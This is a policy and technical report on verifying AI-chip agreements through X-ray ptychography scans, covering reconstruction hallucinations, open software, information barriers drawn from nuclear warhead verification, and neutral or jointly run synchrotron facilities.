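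The network filled in the cone of directions that the scan could not measure, and the team considered the result better in some respects than the standard reconstruction from 16 times as many angles. It may be better, but nobody had measured the missing directions, so a smoother image there is weak evidence of a more accurate one. Avoiding neural networks would not remove the guesswork, because the standard method also fills in the cone, in a separate final step.

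### How often do networks invent things?

Nobody seems to have published a test that planted a trojan in a chip and checked whether a learned reconstruction removed it from the image. The best evidence comes from medicine, where the same kind of calculation turns incomplete measurements into images and small errors can matter a great deal.

An image can look clean and still contain false details. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of brain scans that used a commercial neural network to speed up the imaging. The accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5 per cent of cases, yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, false features in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that there were no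 lesions there.

Many different objects can produce the same measurements, within the noise. The paper calls these objects the feasible set, and the set's diameter is the distance between the two members that differ most. If two chips in the set differ by one small circuit, the data cannot show which chip was in the beam. The paper proves that a method can wrongly add a detail only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurements. The same reasoning should apply to wrongly removing one, since the software is choosing between the same two candidates.

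One reassuring result is that if a method's images are realistic and fit the data, the size of its false details has a computable upper limit. But another result is that any method will add false details below a certain size if it commits to a narrow range of answers consistent with the data, or if it is too insensitive to noise. Better training can't prevent this, because the information isn't in the measurements. The tests used handwritten digits, medical scans and satellite images, so inspectors would still have to work out the limit for a chip scan.

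They would also have to agree on a set of realistic objects, because the upper limit depends on the true object being in that set. If the set contained only normal circuits, the calculation could give a reassuring limit that did not cover trojans.

Learned methods may also make tampering easier. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes earlier mathematical work showing that changes to the raw measurements too small to notice can produce many kinds of false structure. An edit small enough to hide in the noise would probably have little effect on a conventional reconstruction, but a network might amplify it. The paper also warns that whole-image quality measures can miss a local error, and proposes a test that looks for errors locally.

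The sensible rule would be to use networks to help choose where to look, but never to clear a chip. Any region that mattered would then need a denser scan and a conventional reconstruction, which would use up much of the time the networks save. If the states wanted to rely on a network, they could first insert simulated alterations of various sizes into real raw data and check which ones the network erased.

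### The programs already available

Scientists have published a good deal of reconstruction software, but they wrote it for research. The main Argonne and Swiss chip scans described above both used PtychoShelves, from the Paul Scherrer Institute. It combines MATLAB, a commercial programming system, with faster code in C. The institute's *Academic License Agreement* for its MATLAB ptychography package permits only academic, non-commercial use and forbids most copying outside the user's own organisation. It describes the program as a research tool still in development, makes the user responsible for checking the results, and warns that a British company holds patents on ptychography. Two governments could not build an inspection system on the package under these terms, though they could presumably negotiate better ones.

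Argonne's newer program, Pty-Chi, is written in Python and uses PyTorch, a free machine-learning library. The Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's synchrotron, reports that its beamlines use the program in production and that AI features are in development. *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks* (2026) thanks Pty-Chi's lead developer for continued work on the program. The code is open, but according to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, users have to ask the developers for access to the test data.

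PtyPy is older. *day1 introduction to ptypy*, a talk at SOLEIL (Daurer, 2025), dates its first release to 2014 and describes a 2022 upgrade for graphics processors, which Diamond supported. TomoPy, also from Argonne, combines projections into a volume. Its BSD licence lets almost anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and Anaconda's *tomopy* page shows an update in October 2025.

Plenty of reconstruction code is available, but little of it has had the kind of testing an arms inspector would want. The review *Electron Ptychography* (2025) lists around ten open packages for the electron version of the method, but states that being listed does not indicate that a package is accurate or valid.

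### Read it, rebuild it, run it again

Reading the code lets each side look for deliberate tricks and also exposes honest mistakes. The change log for *PyNX*, a package from the European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble, records a fix to an option that could produce the wrong pixel size and object size. In a chip inspection, an error like that could make every wire look too wide or too narrow. Because the log is public, anyone who had used the option could recheck their results.

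The published code is useful only if the facility runs it. A reproducible build would help, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools should get a bit-for-bit identical file. Both governments can then check the facility's copy against their own. PyPI publishes fingerprints for the Pty-Chi files, but these show only that a download matches the upload. For PtyLab, another ptychography package, PyPI (2026) also provides a signed record connecting the file to its publisher. This is useful evidence of the file's origin, but it gives less assurance than two hostile parties building the same file independently.

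The two governments would have to agree on much more than the main program. The benchmarks for *PtyRAD* (2025), another open package, list the exact versions of Python, PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA software, and the precise revisions of the two rival programs tested. An inspection agreement would need a similar list, along with the settings. *phaser* (Gilgenbach, Zhu and LeBeau, 2025) describes a package that takes its instructions from a declarative specification of the reconstruction. Both governments could sign a file like that before the scan.

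Better still, each government can run the reconstruction on its own computers, and then it doesn't matter much what the facility ran. At Argonne, the step that needed the most computing was recovering the phases, which took 362 hours on eight Nvidia V100 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost less than $9,000. The software can process each angle separately, so a state with one processor for each of the 349 angles could finish this step in a little over eight hours.

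The Argonne specimen was tiny. If the work grew in proportion to the area, a square millimetre of similar thickness would take about 1.2 million processor-hours. A thousand V100s would need about seven weeks, which would cost around $3.7 million at the same price. That is a lot for a university but very little for a government worried about a rival's AI programme. The V100 is also an old processor, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

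Storing the data is manageable too. *Ptychopy* (2022) reports that the same model of detector produces 6 gigabytes a second when recording 3,000 patterns a second, or 2 megabytes per pattern. The 21 million Argonne patterns would therefore take up about 42 terabytes before compression, which fits on a few hard drives. The paper also predicts that detectors at the upgraded synchrotron will produce up to several terabytes a second. At that rate, copying the data might become harder than processing them.

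Each government should also use a program that the other did not write. *Predicting ptychography probe positions using single-shot phase retrieval neural network* (Du and Deng, 2024) tested a method for correcting beam positions, and its data were processed with an Argonne program called Tike and again with PtychoShelves. The results were consistent except in one case, where Tike produced a blurry image and PtychoShelves failed to find the expected structures at all. The paper did not claim that the two programs were equivalent.

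The comparison is encouraging, but the programs were not fully independent because both used the same algorithm to recover the phases. A mistake in that algorithm's assumptions would have affected both images. Pty-Chi also includes the algorithm that PtychoShelves used to process the Argonne chip scan. Two governments would learn more by comparing programs that use different algorithms as well as different code.

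The governments should not expect identical images from separate runs of the code. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and the laminography network starts from random values. The governments would need to agree in advance how large a difference they will tolerate, and apply that limit to each small region, because an average over the whole image could hide a missing circuit.

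Commercial arrangements could also make the reconstruction program less independent of the detector. In a related field, the Swiss company DECTRIS (2026) announced that it had taken over distribution and support of XDS, a leading program for turning crystal diffraction patterns into usable data. It promised to track whether the program's results stay consistent on new hardware, which would also be useful in an inspection. But DECTRIS also makes the Eiger detectors that recorded the chip scans. If one company supplied both the detector and the reconstruction program, a state that distrusted the company would want an alternative to at least one of them.

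### Should the two sides develop the code in public?

A government can reach a private conclusion without open code by running its own secret program on the shared data. Open code becomes important when the governments disagree. If two secret programs produced different images, neither side could show the other where the difference came from. With open code, they could compare the calculations step by step to find where the results diverged.

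Harack and colleagues argue more broadly that rivals must develop some of the hardware and software for verifying AI agreements either together or in public. American and Soviet technical teams set a precedent for joint development when they worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. But even the United States and China might miss a flaw when working together, and a public project could draw on other states, companies and independent researchers. Harack and colleagues suggest large bug bounties, which are cash prizes for finding serious flaws. Only new flaws would earn a prize, which would give finders a reason to report quickly, and the prizes could grow as the system matured.

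The idea of a bounty comes from work on other subjects, but it fits X-ray reconstruction well. A bounty could reward anyone who designs an alteration to a chip that the agreed software fails to show, or who makes the software display a circuit that isn't there. Contestants could work on simulated data from a published design, so no state would have to expose a real chip. However, few people are experts in ptychography, and publishing the code does not guarantee that enough of them will read it.

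Publishing the reconstruction code also lets a cheating state study it. The state could simulate a trojan, run it through the code, and revise the trojan until it no longer showed up. Harack and colleagues face a similar problem with tests of AI models, and recommend keeping the infrastructure public but some of the test content secret. For chips, that would mean publishing the reconstruction code but still choosing the scan angles and regions at the last minute. This would not help against a trojan too small for any of the permitted scans to detect. On balance, publishing the code still seems better, since each state would have to assume that the other's intelligence service could obtain secret code anyway.

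### What the code cannot settle

Even perfect code will produce a false image if the raw data is falsified. The code also depends on other software and hardware that few people examine. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a malicious one can insert behaviour that appears nowhere in the source. Reproducible builds do not catch this if everyone uses the same malicious compiler. Building the program with unrelated compilers and comparing how the results behave would make the attack much harder.

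Open reconstruction code can depend on a single company's closed software. TomoPy has a free licence, but in September 2026 Debian, a free operating system, listed it for removal from its next version because of faults in packages it relies on, including Nvidia's CUDA toolkit. This was a maintenance problem, unrelated to sabotage.

The processors pose a harder problem, because China might end up using American-designed chips to check whether other American-designed chips contain trojans. Harack and colleagues warn that a claim from a digital system is usually reliable only if every layer beneath it is. They advise assuming that any system has security flaws unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny.

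This warning applies less when each state computes the image itself. A hidden circuit in the inspecting state's processors would have to recognise the data from a particular chip scan and erase a particular feature without leaving other signs. This would be very unlikely to work if the state ran the calculation on several kinds of processor, including some bought before the agreement. Pty-Chi already works on both Intel and Nvidia graphics processors, and a state could adapt it for its own processors.

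If the inspected state refused to let the raw data leave the facility, both states would have to trust a single computer. This case is harder because a flaw in that computer could mislead them both.

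## What would a scan reveal about the chip's design, and can that be limited?

An inspected state may refuse to let the raw data leave the facility, because anyone who has the data can compute the chip's layout. It could allow a scan of only part of the chip, or insist on an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Researchers have worked on such barriers for nuclear warheads since the early 1990s. None has yet satisfied both sides, mainly because a device that hides its measurements could also report a false result without the inspectors being able to tell.

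### What the image gives away

A sharp scan shows where the wires run, how the layers connect and, at the finest resolution, the shape of individual transistors. An engineer can follow the wires between transistors to work out the circuit diagram.

The scan also reveals something about the factory, such as how closely it can space wires and how thick it makes each layer. A competitor would learn what to aim for, but not the chemicals, temperatures and sequence of steps needed to achieve it.

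Designers build chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that recur all over the chip. Dick James, an emeritus fellow at TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, says in IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* that imaging small areas is enough to recover most of the library.

A scan does not show the programs or AI models that ran on the chip, since ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Secret keys that the maker burned into fuses might be visible, so the owner should stop relying on those keys before handing over the chip. X-rays probably also miss changes in doping, the traces of impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, because doping barely alters the silicon's density. This protects one of the factory's secrets but also makes it possible to hide a trojan in the doping. New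 Electronics' *Trust no-one* describes a proof of concept from the University of Bochum in which changing only the doping made a random number generator more predictable.

Designers would resist a scan because a rival could use it to copy their work or search for weaknesses to attack. The manufacturer, which may be in a third country, also has reasons to object. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators in the United States, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, so a scan that the United States agreed to would also expose Taiwanese manufacturing methods.

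A rival can already buy many commercial chips and take them apart, so scanning those chips would mostly save it time. The inspected state would lose much more from a scan of a chip that isn't on sale or that only the military uses.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that states have accepted similar risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors in. But those inspections mostly involved simple measurements, and inspectors did not obtain weapon designs. The precedent is only partly reassuring because a scan records the chip's design.

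### A chip with a public design

The problem is much easier with a purpose-built verification chip, because its design can be public. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) applies the same idea, an open design checked by imaging, to trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are the protected parts of a computer. Users then need not trust the manufacturer. But according to *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a post on the hardware blog Bunnie Studios, "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware" if there is no practical way to check a complex chip.

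The designers could also choose an older manufacturing process, whose secrets are worth less. James thinks X-ray scanning is best used on chips with larger features anyway.

The maker of an AI accelerator, by contrast, will not publish its layout, and the chip's features are among the smallest in production. An agreement should therefore put as much of the monitoring as possible on the open chip. The accelerator would still be under some suspicion, because it might contain a hidden connection that bypasses the guarantee processor. The rest of this section is mainly about chips like the accelerator, whose owners want to keep the design secret.

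### Where the design could leak

Beamline staff usually watch a rough image form during the scan, to check that the specimen is in place and in focus. They could photograph the screen or remember what they saw. In a British-Norwegian exercise on nuclear inspections, described below, the hosts had visitors hand over phones and watches, notionally change clothes, and walk through a metal detector. The hosts also issued numbered notepads and read the notes before anyone left. An inspected state would want similar controls at a synchrotron, but it might be a guest there, with no right to search the staff.

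The finished image needs the closest guarding because it is small enough to smuggle out. At one byte per voxel, the 3.3 billion voxels in the image from the Argonne scan take up 3.3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Recording only whether each voxel is metal reduces that to about 0.4 gigabytes. The raw data would fill several hard drives, which an insider would have trouble carrying away unnoticed.

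Deleting the main copy of a scan may leave backups in the facility's storage system and other copies in the detector's memory, the preview software and the computers that produced the image. Data could also leave through remote access, whether used by intruders or by scientists who normally follow their experiments from home. The inspected state would therefore want an isolated network, new disks for each scan and the right to destroy the disks afterwards.

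The specimen is also a copy of the design, and anyone who keeps it can scan it again. The inspected state will want to take it back or watch it being destroyed, but then nobody could check a disputed result by scanning it again. It would be better to keep the specimen in a jointly sealed store that neither government can open alone.

### Scanning only part of the chip

The two states could agree on which regions of the chip the beam may scan. Motor limits on the stage and a metal plate with a small opening would help enforce this limit, and both sides could log the stage's position. Cutting out the permitted region and giving the facility only that piece would be more secure, but it would bring back the risk of a swap.

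If the inspected state chose the regions, it could put a trojan elsewhere, so the inspectors need to choose at random. Suppose they divide a chip into 100 equal regions, one of which contains a trojan. Scanning ten gives them a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If every chip in the batch has the same trojan, they can scan ten fresh random regions on each of ten chips, and their chance rises to

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

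By then they will also have seen, on average, 65 per cent of the design. As long as people look at the images, the chance of finding the trojan equals the share of the layout they have seen. Choosing which regions to view can improve that chance only if the inspectors have some idea where a trojan would be.

Another option is to limit the scan's resolution. A 500-nanometre scan would show roughly where the large blocks are, but not the individual wires. That is enough to answer some questions. Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) discusses infrared images of a 22-nanometre chip that are too coarse to show single memory cells, but can still be used to set an upper limit on how many bits a block of memory could hold, and so how much hidden code could fit there. A coarse scan could rule out a large hidden memory, but it would miss a trojan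 made of a few gates.

### A sealed computer that reports only a match

An information barrier could examine the whole chip without showing it to anyone. Nobody appears to have built one for chip scans, but the parts are familiar. Before the inspectors choose a chip, the inspected state would publish a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to the reference design. The fingerprint should cover both the design file and a long random number, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the design. During the scan, the detector would send its data to a sealed computer in a shielded room. The inspected state would load the design file and random number, and the computer would check them against the fingerprint, reconstruct the chip from the scan and compare it with the design. A green or red lamp would show whether they matched, and then the computer would erase its data.

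Setting the tolerance would be difficult, because manufactured chips never match their design files exactly. To catch a small trojan, the computer must compare the two in small blocks. Cubes half a micrometre wide would divide the Argonne volume into about 73,000 blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing the comparison by accident, a chip with no trojan would get a red lamp about 7 per cent of the time. A square millimetre of chip at the same thickness has 31 million blocks, so the same failure rate would produce about 31 false alarms. Keeping the risk of any false alarm in that area to 1 per cent would require a rate of about one in three billion per block. A looser tolerance would achieve that, but would also make a trojan easier to hide.

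A green lamp means only that the chip matches the committed design, so a chip whose designers put a trojan in the design file would pass too. To guard against this, either someone from the inspecting state must examine the design, or the computer must compare the chip with another chip that the inspecting state already trusts. This limit may be the arrangement's biggest weakness for a secret accelerator, but it is not a problem for an open verification chip, because anyone can study its design.

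A person could do part of the judging. Harack and colleagues discuss human assessors who examine secret material but may transmit only a yes or a no for each judgement. For a chip scan, an assessor could decide whether each block the software had flagged was a harmless defect. Even a separate one-bit answer for each of the 73,000 blocks would total only about 9 kilobytes, compared with 3.3 gigabytes for the image. People can recognise oddities that no programmer anticipated, but they also remember what they have seen. The inspected state would fear what an assessor from the inspecting state might tell colleagues at home. If the inspected state supplied the assessor, the inspecting state would have little reason to believe the answers.

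### The barrier that Britain and Norway built

Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so Norway could not lawfully learn how a warhead works. The device they built, which they describe in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), checks whether a sealed container holds a declared radioactive material. A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays leaving the container, and an electronic unit compares them with those expected from the material. The unit shows a green or red light and deletes the measurements at once.

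Both countries built a prototype from the same design, using ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then take the original apart to look for changes. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

The first field test took place in June 2009, in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The countries exchanged roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. The "warhead" contained cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but the host supplied the equipment, and during the exercise the inspectors did not test whether it was genuine. The test therefore showed that the device could work in an inspection, but not that it could resist cheating by the host.

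The later version checks whether plutonium is present and whether the isotope ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The team improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to see which was easier to authenticate.

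Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the information barrier is a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in practice. In a 2010 exercise, the British hosts would not explain how their containers were made or hand over building plans, for security reasons. Because the Norwegian inspectors had too little information about everything around the barrier, they could not rule out that the hosts would fool the detector, and they never developed a suitable inspection strategy.

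Publishing the method helped others find faults in it. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reanalysed gamma-ray data from the project. Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks in the data, and they concluded that the designers had given too little attention to background radiation. These problems remained after two friendly governments had worked for years on a fairly simple measurement, and a chip barrier would be far more complicated.

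### Comparing warheads without measuring the secret

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, researchers in the United States, tried to avoid recording the secret at all by borrowing the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains zero-knowledge verification with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If the buckets match in all nine, he can be fairly confident about the tenth. Alice then empties one bag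 into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob checks that the totals are equal without learning how many marbles were in the bags.

The version in Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, uses neutrons. The host secretly preloads an array of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The array then records neutrons passing through the inspected warhead, on top of the preload. In each detector, the total is

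(N_max − N_reference) + N_inspected

where N_reference and N_inspected are the counts behind the genuine and inspected warheads, and N_max is the count with nothing in the way. If the warheads are the same, every detector shows N_max apart from random noise, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

A cheating host could bring a fake warhead and a preload to match it, so the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded array goes with which object. With one reference warhead and one inspected warhead, a fake and its matching preload have an even chance of being paired. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

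The 2014 evidence came from calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a later laboratory test. Arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood stood in for warheads. The seven detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The team summed ten exposures for each test and expected about 1,191 bubbles in every detector.

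The arrangement that matched the reference gave the expected flat result. The team also tried four fakes. Swapping the left and right sides, adding a steel cube and removing one were easy to detect. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a result that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter limit or repeated tests for differences of that size. They used one neutron energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material.

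They also calculated how often a cheat would get away with it. With n objects and one mismatched object and preload, the chance is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

where β is the chance that a wrong pairing passes the test. For ten objects and β of 10 per cent, this gives 19 per cent, and more rounds would reduce it.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found the approach promising but fragile. The host could present identical, empty objects, so the inspector still needs one warhead that is known to be real. Errors can also leak secrets. If the warhead is slightly out of place, its edges appear in the picture, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload. A fake also exposes part of the preload, so the inspector cannot safely test whether the system rejects fakes. The researchers suggest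 pooling the bubbles from all the detectors before anyone can see where they came from, but they are not sure that even this would be safe.

### What would work for chips?

The preloading method probably wouldn't work for chip scans. The Argonne scan would need about 1.4 trillion preloads, one for each pixel of each cropped pattern. Diffraction patterns are also very bright in the middle and faint at the edges, where the finest details show up. If the brightest pixel received a million X-rays, the host would have to top up every pixel to about a million, with random noise of around a thousand. That noise would swamp the few X-rays that a pixel at the edge might receive from the chip.

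Two genuine chips also differ slightly in their wiring, and either may sit a few nanometres out of place. The wiring differences and the misalignment would both disturb the patterns, so the result would not be blank and part of the secret would leak.

Another warhead experiment hid the object behind a secret filter, so inspectors could measure only the two together. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors can then infer only upper limits for the object. A three-dimensional chip scan would tend to defeat such a filter because it separates layers at different depths, so it could separate the filter from the chip.

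The inspector's late choice carries over much better. Marleau and colleagues consider it one of the most valuable parts of the protocol, and it doesn't depend on neutrons. The inspected state could prepare ten identical sealed computers, and the inspectors could pick nine to take apart and one to use. If one computer had been doctored, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being the one used. This safeguard assumes that taking a computer apart reveals the doctoring, which is doubtful if the change is inside a processor.

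Joint design, swappable parts and published software would carry over from the British-Norwegian project. But chip inspectors need to know that the design itself is safe, and the warhead methods don't help with that because they compare an object with an agreed isotope ratio or with another warhead.

### Inspecting Huawei's equipment under British supervision

Britain has tried a different arrangement, in which people examine a foreign company's technology directly but under controlled conditions. The Chinese company Huawei supplied equipment for British telephone networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) describes a centre in Banbury that belonged to a company indirectly owned by Huawei. The centre held Huawei's source code and searched the products for security risks. A government-led board supervised the centre under arrangements dating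 from 2010.

The obvious worry was that Huawei might pressure the centre, which it owned. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The centre was also willing to report bad news. The board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, but it offered only limited assurance in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018). In the following year's report, it found further significant problems in Huawei's engineering. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state.

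The centre could read source code, but Britain also needed to know that the software running in its networks came from that code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the aim that the centre should be able to show this routinely. A chip inspector would face a similar difficulty, and the purpose of a scan is to connect the reviewed design with the chip in use.

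The centre shows that a company may open its secrets to close inspection if it wants the business enough. Huawei needed British customers, and Britain could refuse to buy. Two rival states might have no such leverage over each other. A design centre for accelerators would also need reviewers whom the inspecting state trusted, and they would remember the design when they went home. Still, these reviewers could answer the question that cannot be answered with the sealed computer, because they would read the design.

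### The more it hides, the less anyone can check

Harack and colleagues describe a general transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. For a chip scan, the choices are roughly as follows.

| What the inspectors receive | What they learn about the chip | What they can still check |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw data | The layout of every scanned region | The whole reconstruction, by repeating it themselves |
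| Images of some regions | The layout there, and much of the cell library | Whether the images look plausible and match the design |
| Pass or fail for each small block | Where the chip departs from the design | Whether the system finds alterations they planted |
| One pass or fail for the whole scan | Almost nothing | Whether the system rejects chips they altered |

Data fingerprints, last-minute choices and altered test chips would all still work behind a barrier. But the inspected state could program the sealed computer to ignore only that state's trojan, and the test chips would not expose this. Inspectors could look for the trojan themselves if they had the raw data, but the barrier exists to withhold it from them.

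If the red lamp lights, the inspected state will blame a manufacturing defect, and nobody can contradict it without an image. The states could agree that a failed block must be opened to a joint team, which would see only half a micrometre of the chip. The inspected state might then suspect the inspectors of arranging failures where they wanted to look. A limit on the number of openings would reassure it, but a state determined to cheat might use up the limit with harmless defects.

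### Open the equipment, hide only the chip

The best way around the conflict is to keep only the chip secret. Both states would have the full plans of the detector, the computer and the software. They would test the system on chips that hold no secrets, take spare units apart, and seal the system before the secret chip arrived. The inspecting state would not need to see the image if it knew exactly how the machine would process it.

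Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, took this a long way. They built a warhead barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The designers of the 1970s had no reason to plant a flaw for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The device sorts 262,144 gamma-ray counts into 12 energy bands and compares them with a reference, using

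χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

where M is the measured count in a band and T is the reference count. It could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

A chip scan produces far too much data for a machine like that. The prototype takes about 50 microseconds to record one event. At that pace, reading the Argonne data once would take more than six months, even after the researchers had shrunk the patterns. The reconstruction went through the data 600 times. The sealed computer would therefore have to use modern processors with billions of transistors, which neither side can fully inspect. The detector also has complex electronics, and its manufacturer might not agree to publish their design.

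The two states could get around part of this by each bringing a computer. Both machines would receive the same data inside a shielded room that the inspected state controls, and each would have a single lamp that can light up only at a fixed time. The inspecting state could trust the result from its own computer, and the inspected state wouldn't have to trust that computer, because its lamp can reveal only one bit per scan and the machine would never leave the room intact. This is an inference from how such barriers work, and nobody seems to have tried it with X-ray data. Harack and colleagues propose a related idea on a larger scale, a data centre verified by both sides that can run computations without exposing private data.

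Two computers would not help if the detector fed both of them false data. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) addresses the equivalent problem for warheads with a sensor whose material produces trustworthy data without trusted electronics. No such sensor seems to exist for a synchrotron, where a detector may have to record thousands of patterns a second. The states would therefore have to examine detectors jointly and choose one at random, which a neutral host might make easier to arrange.

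Complete openness about the equipment also does not solve the problem of the secret reference design. If the inspected state will not let anyone on the other side read that design, even a perfect barrier can show only that the factory followed it.

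## Would a neutral or jointly run facility be trusted?

The operators of a synchrotron in a neutral country have less reason to falsify a chip scan than operators in either rival state. Both rivals would probably trust a neutral facility more than they trust each other's laboratories, but their trust would depend heavily on who controlled the equipment and who could keep inspectors out. Since 2022, research centres in Europe have excluded Russian institutions that helped to pay for them, so a state can't assume that part-ownership of a facility will give its inspectors access.

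### Who would hold the keys?

The easiest option is to rent time at a neutral country's existing synchrotron, as many companies do. The two rivals could also pay for a dedicated beamline there and run it together, or an international body could own the whole facility, including the ring. No agreement has settled who would control what, but the likely division is as follows.

| | Hired time | Joint beamline | International facility |
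|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Host institute | Host owns the hall, both rivals lock the beamline | International body, on the host country's land |
| Beamline staff | Host's employees | A team from both rivals | The body's employees |
| Detector and sample stage | Host institute | Both rivals | International body |
| Network and data storage | Host institute | Both rivals, on a separate network | International body |
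| Accelerator | Host institute | Host institute | The body, or a national laboratory working for it |
| Power to stop work | Host institute or government | Either rival, or the host | The body's council, or the host government |

If the rivals hired time at a neutral country's facility, the host's employees could still swap the specimen or edit the scan. The main improvement is that they would have less motive to, but either rival could bribe a technician, and the host government might want a favour from one of the rivals. The inspected state would also have to worry about the host country learning its chip's design.

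A joint beamline would take most of these opportunities away from the host. Accelerator laboratories already divide the work similarly. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, only 91 of the 2,769 permanent staff are research physicists, according to The National's *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (2026). They work alongside thousands of visiting scientists, and countries outside CERN help pay for the detectors.

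SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan, is a closer precedent. A Turkish consortium funds and operates a new beamline there, with some of its time reserved for users from Türkiye (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025, *SESAME*). Two rival governments could ask a host for similar terms and share the beamline.

International ownership may provide less independence than it seems to. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, has 13 shareholders from 11 countries, but Germany holds 57 per cent through DESY, a German national laboratory. DESY also runs the accelerator, according to European XFEL's 2024 management report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*. At SESAME, the host country also had a large role. Jordan provided the land and the money for the building, and a Jordanian government minister later became director.

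### The argument for a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues argue in detail for neutral hosting, although for a data centre rather than an X-ray facility. In their scheme, a state runs its AI systems in its own data centre and brings sensitive records to a neutral one for checking. A third country or an international institution runs the neutral site. Both rivals verify and monitor the site, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.

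States tend to trust hardware more when it is on their own territory, because a host can control which people and equipment reach a site and can listen for signals coming out. If one rival hosts the site, the other will worry more about theft and tampering. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country might be one of the best overall locations. They suggest having sites in several countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close the only one. A second site could also check a disputed result.

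Harack and colleagues say the rivals could guard the site themselves, much as a country guards its embassy, but the host could still seize it by force. Each rival might therefore want the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without asking the other. The main technical obstacles are security problems that have no publicly known robust solution and are harder to solve because both rivals must verify the site. Harack and colleagues still think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they acknowledge that such a site may prove infeasible.

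They also describe a smaller "hardware verification facility", where both sides bring in equipment and examine it together. This is the closest thing in their report to a shared beamline. If one state tests a device in private, the other may suspect it of altering the device. That matters less for a chip that inspectors have cut up for a scan, because nobody will put it back into service. But whoever is alone with the specimen could still alter the evidence before the other side sees it.

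### A beamline is harder to seal

A light source exists to let scientists in, so it cannot exclude almost everybody the way a data centre can. European XFEL had 1,252 users from 27 countries in 2024, and 134 guests from other institutions were working there at the end of the year. Technicians also carried out about 990 planned jobs during its summer and winter maintenance breaks. At a site like this, the rule that nothing enters or leaves without both rivals' consent could apply only to a sealed beamline with its own door, computers and specimen store.

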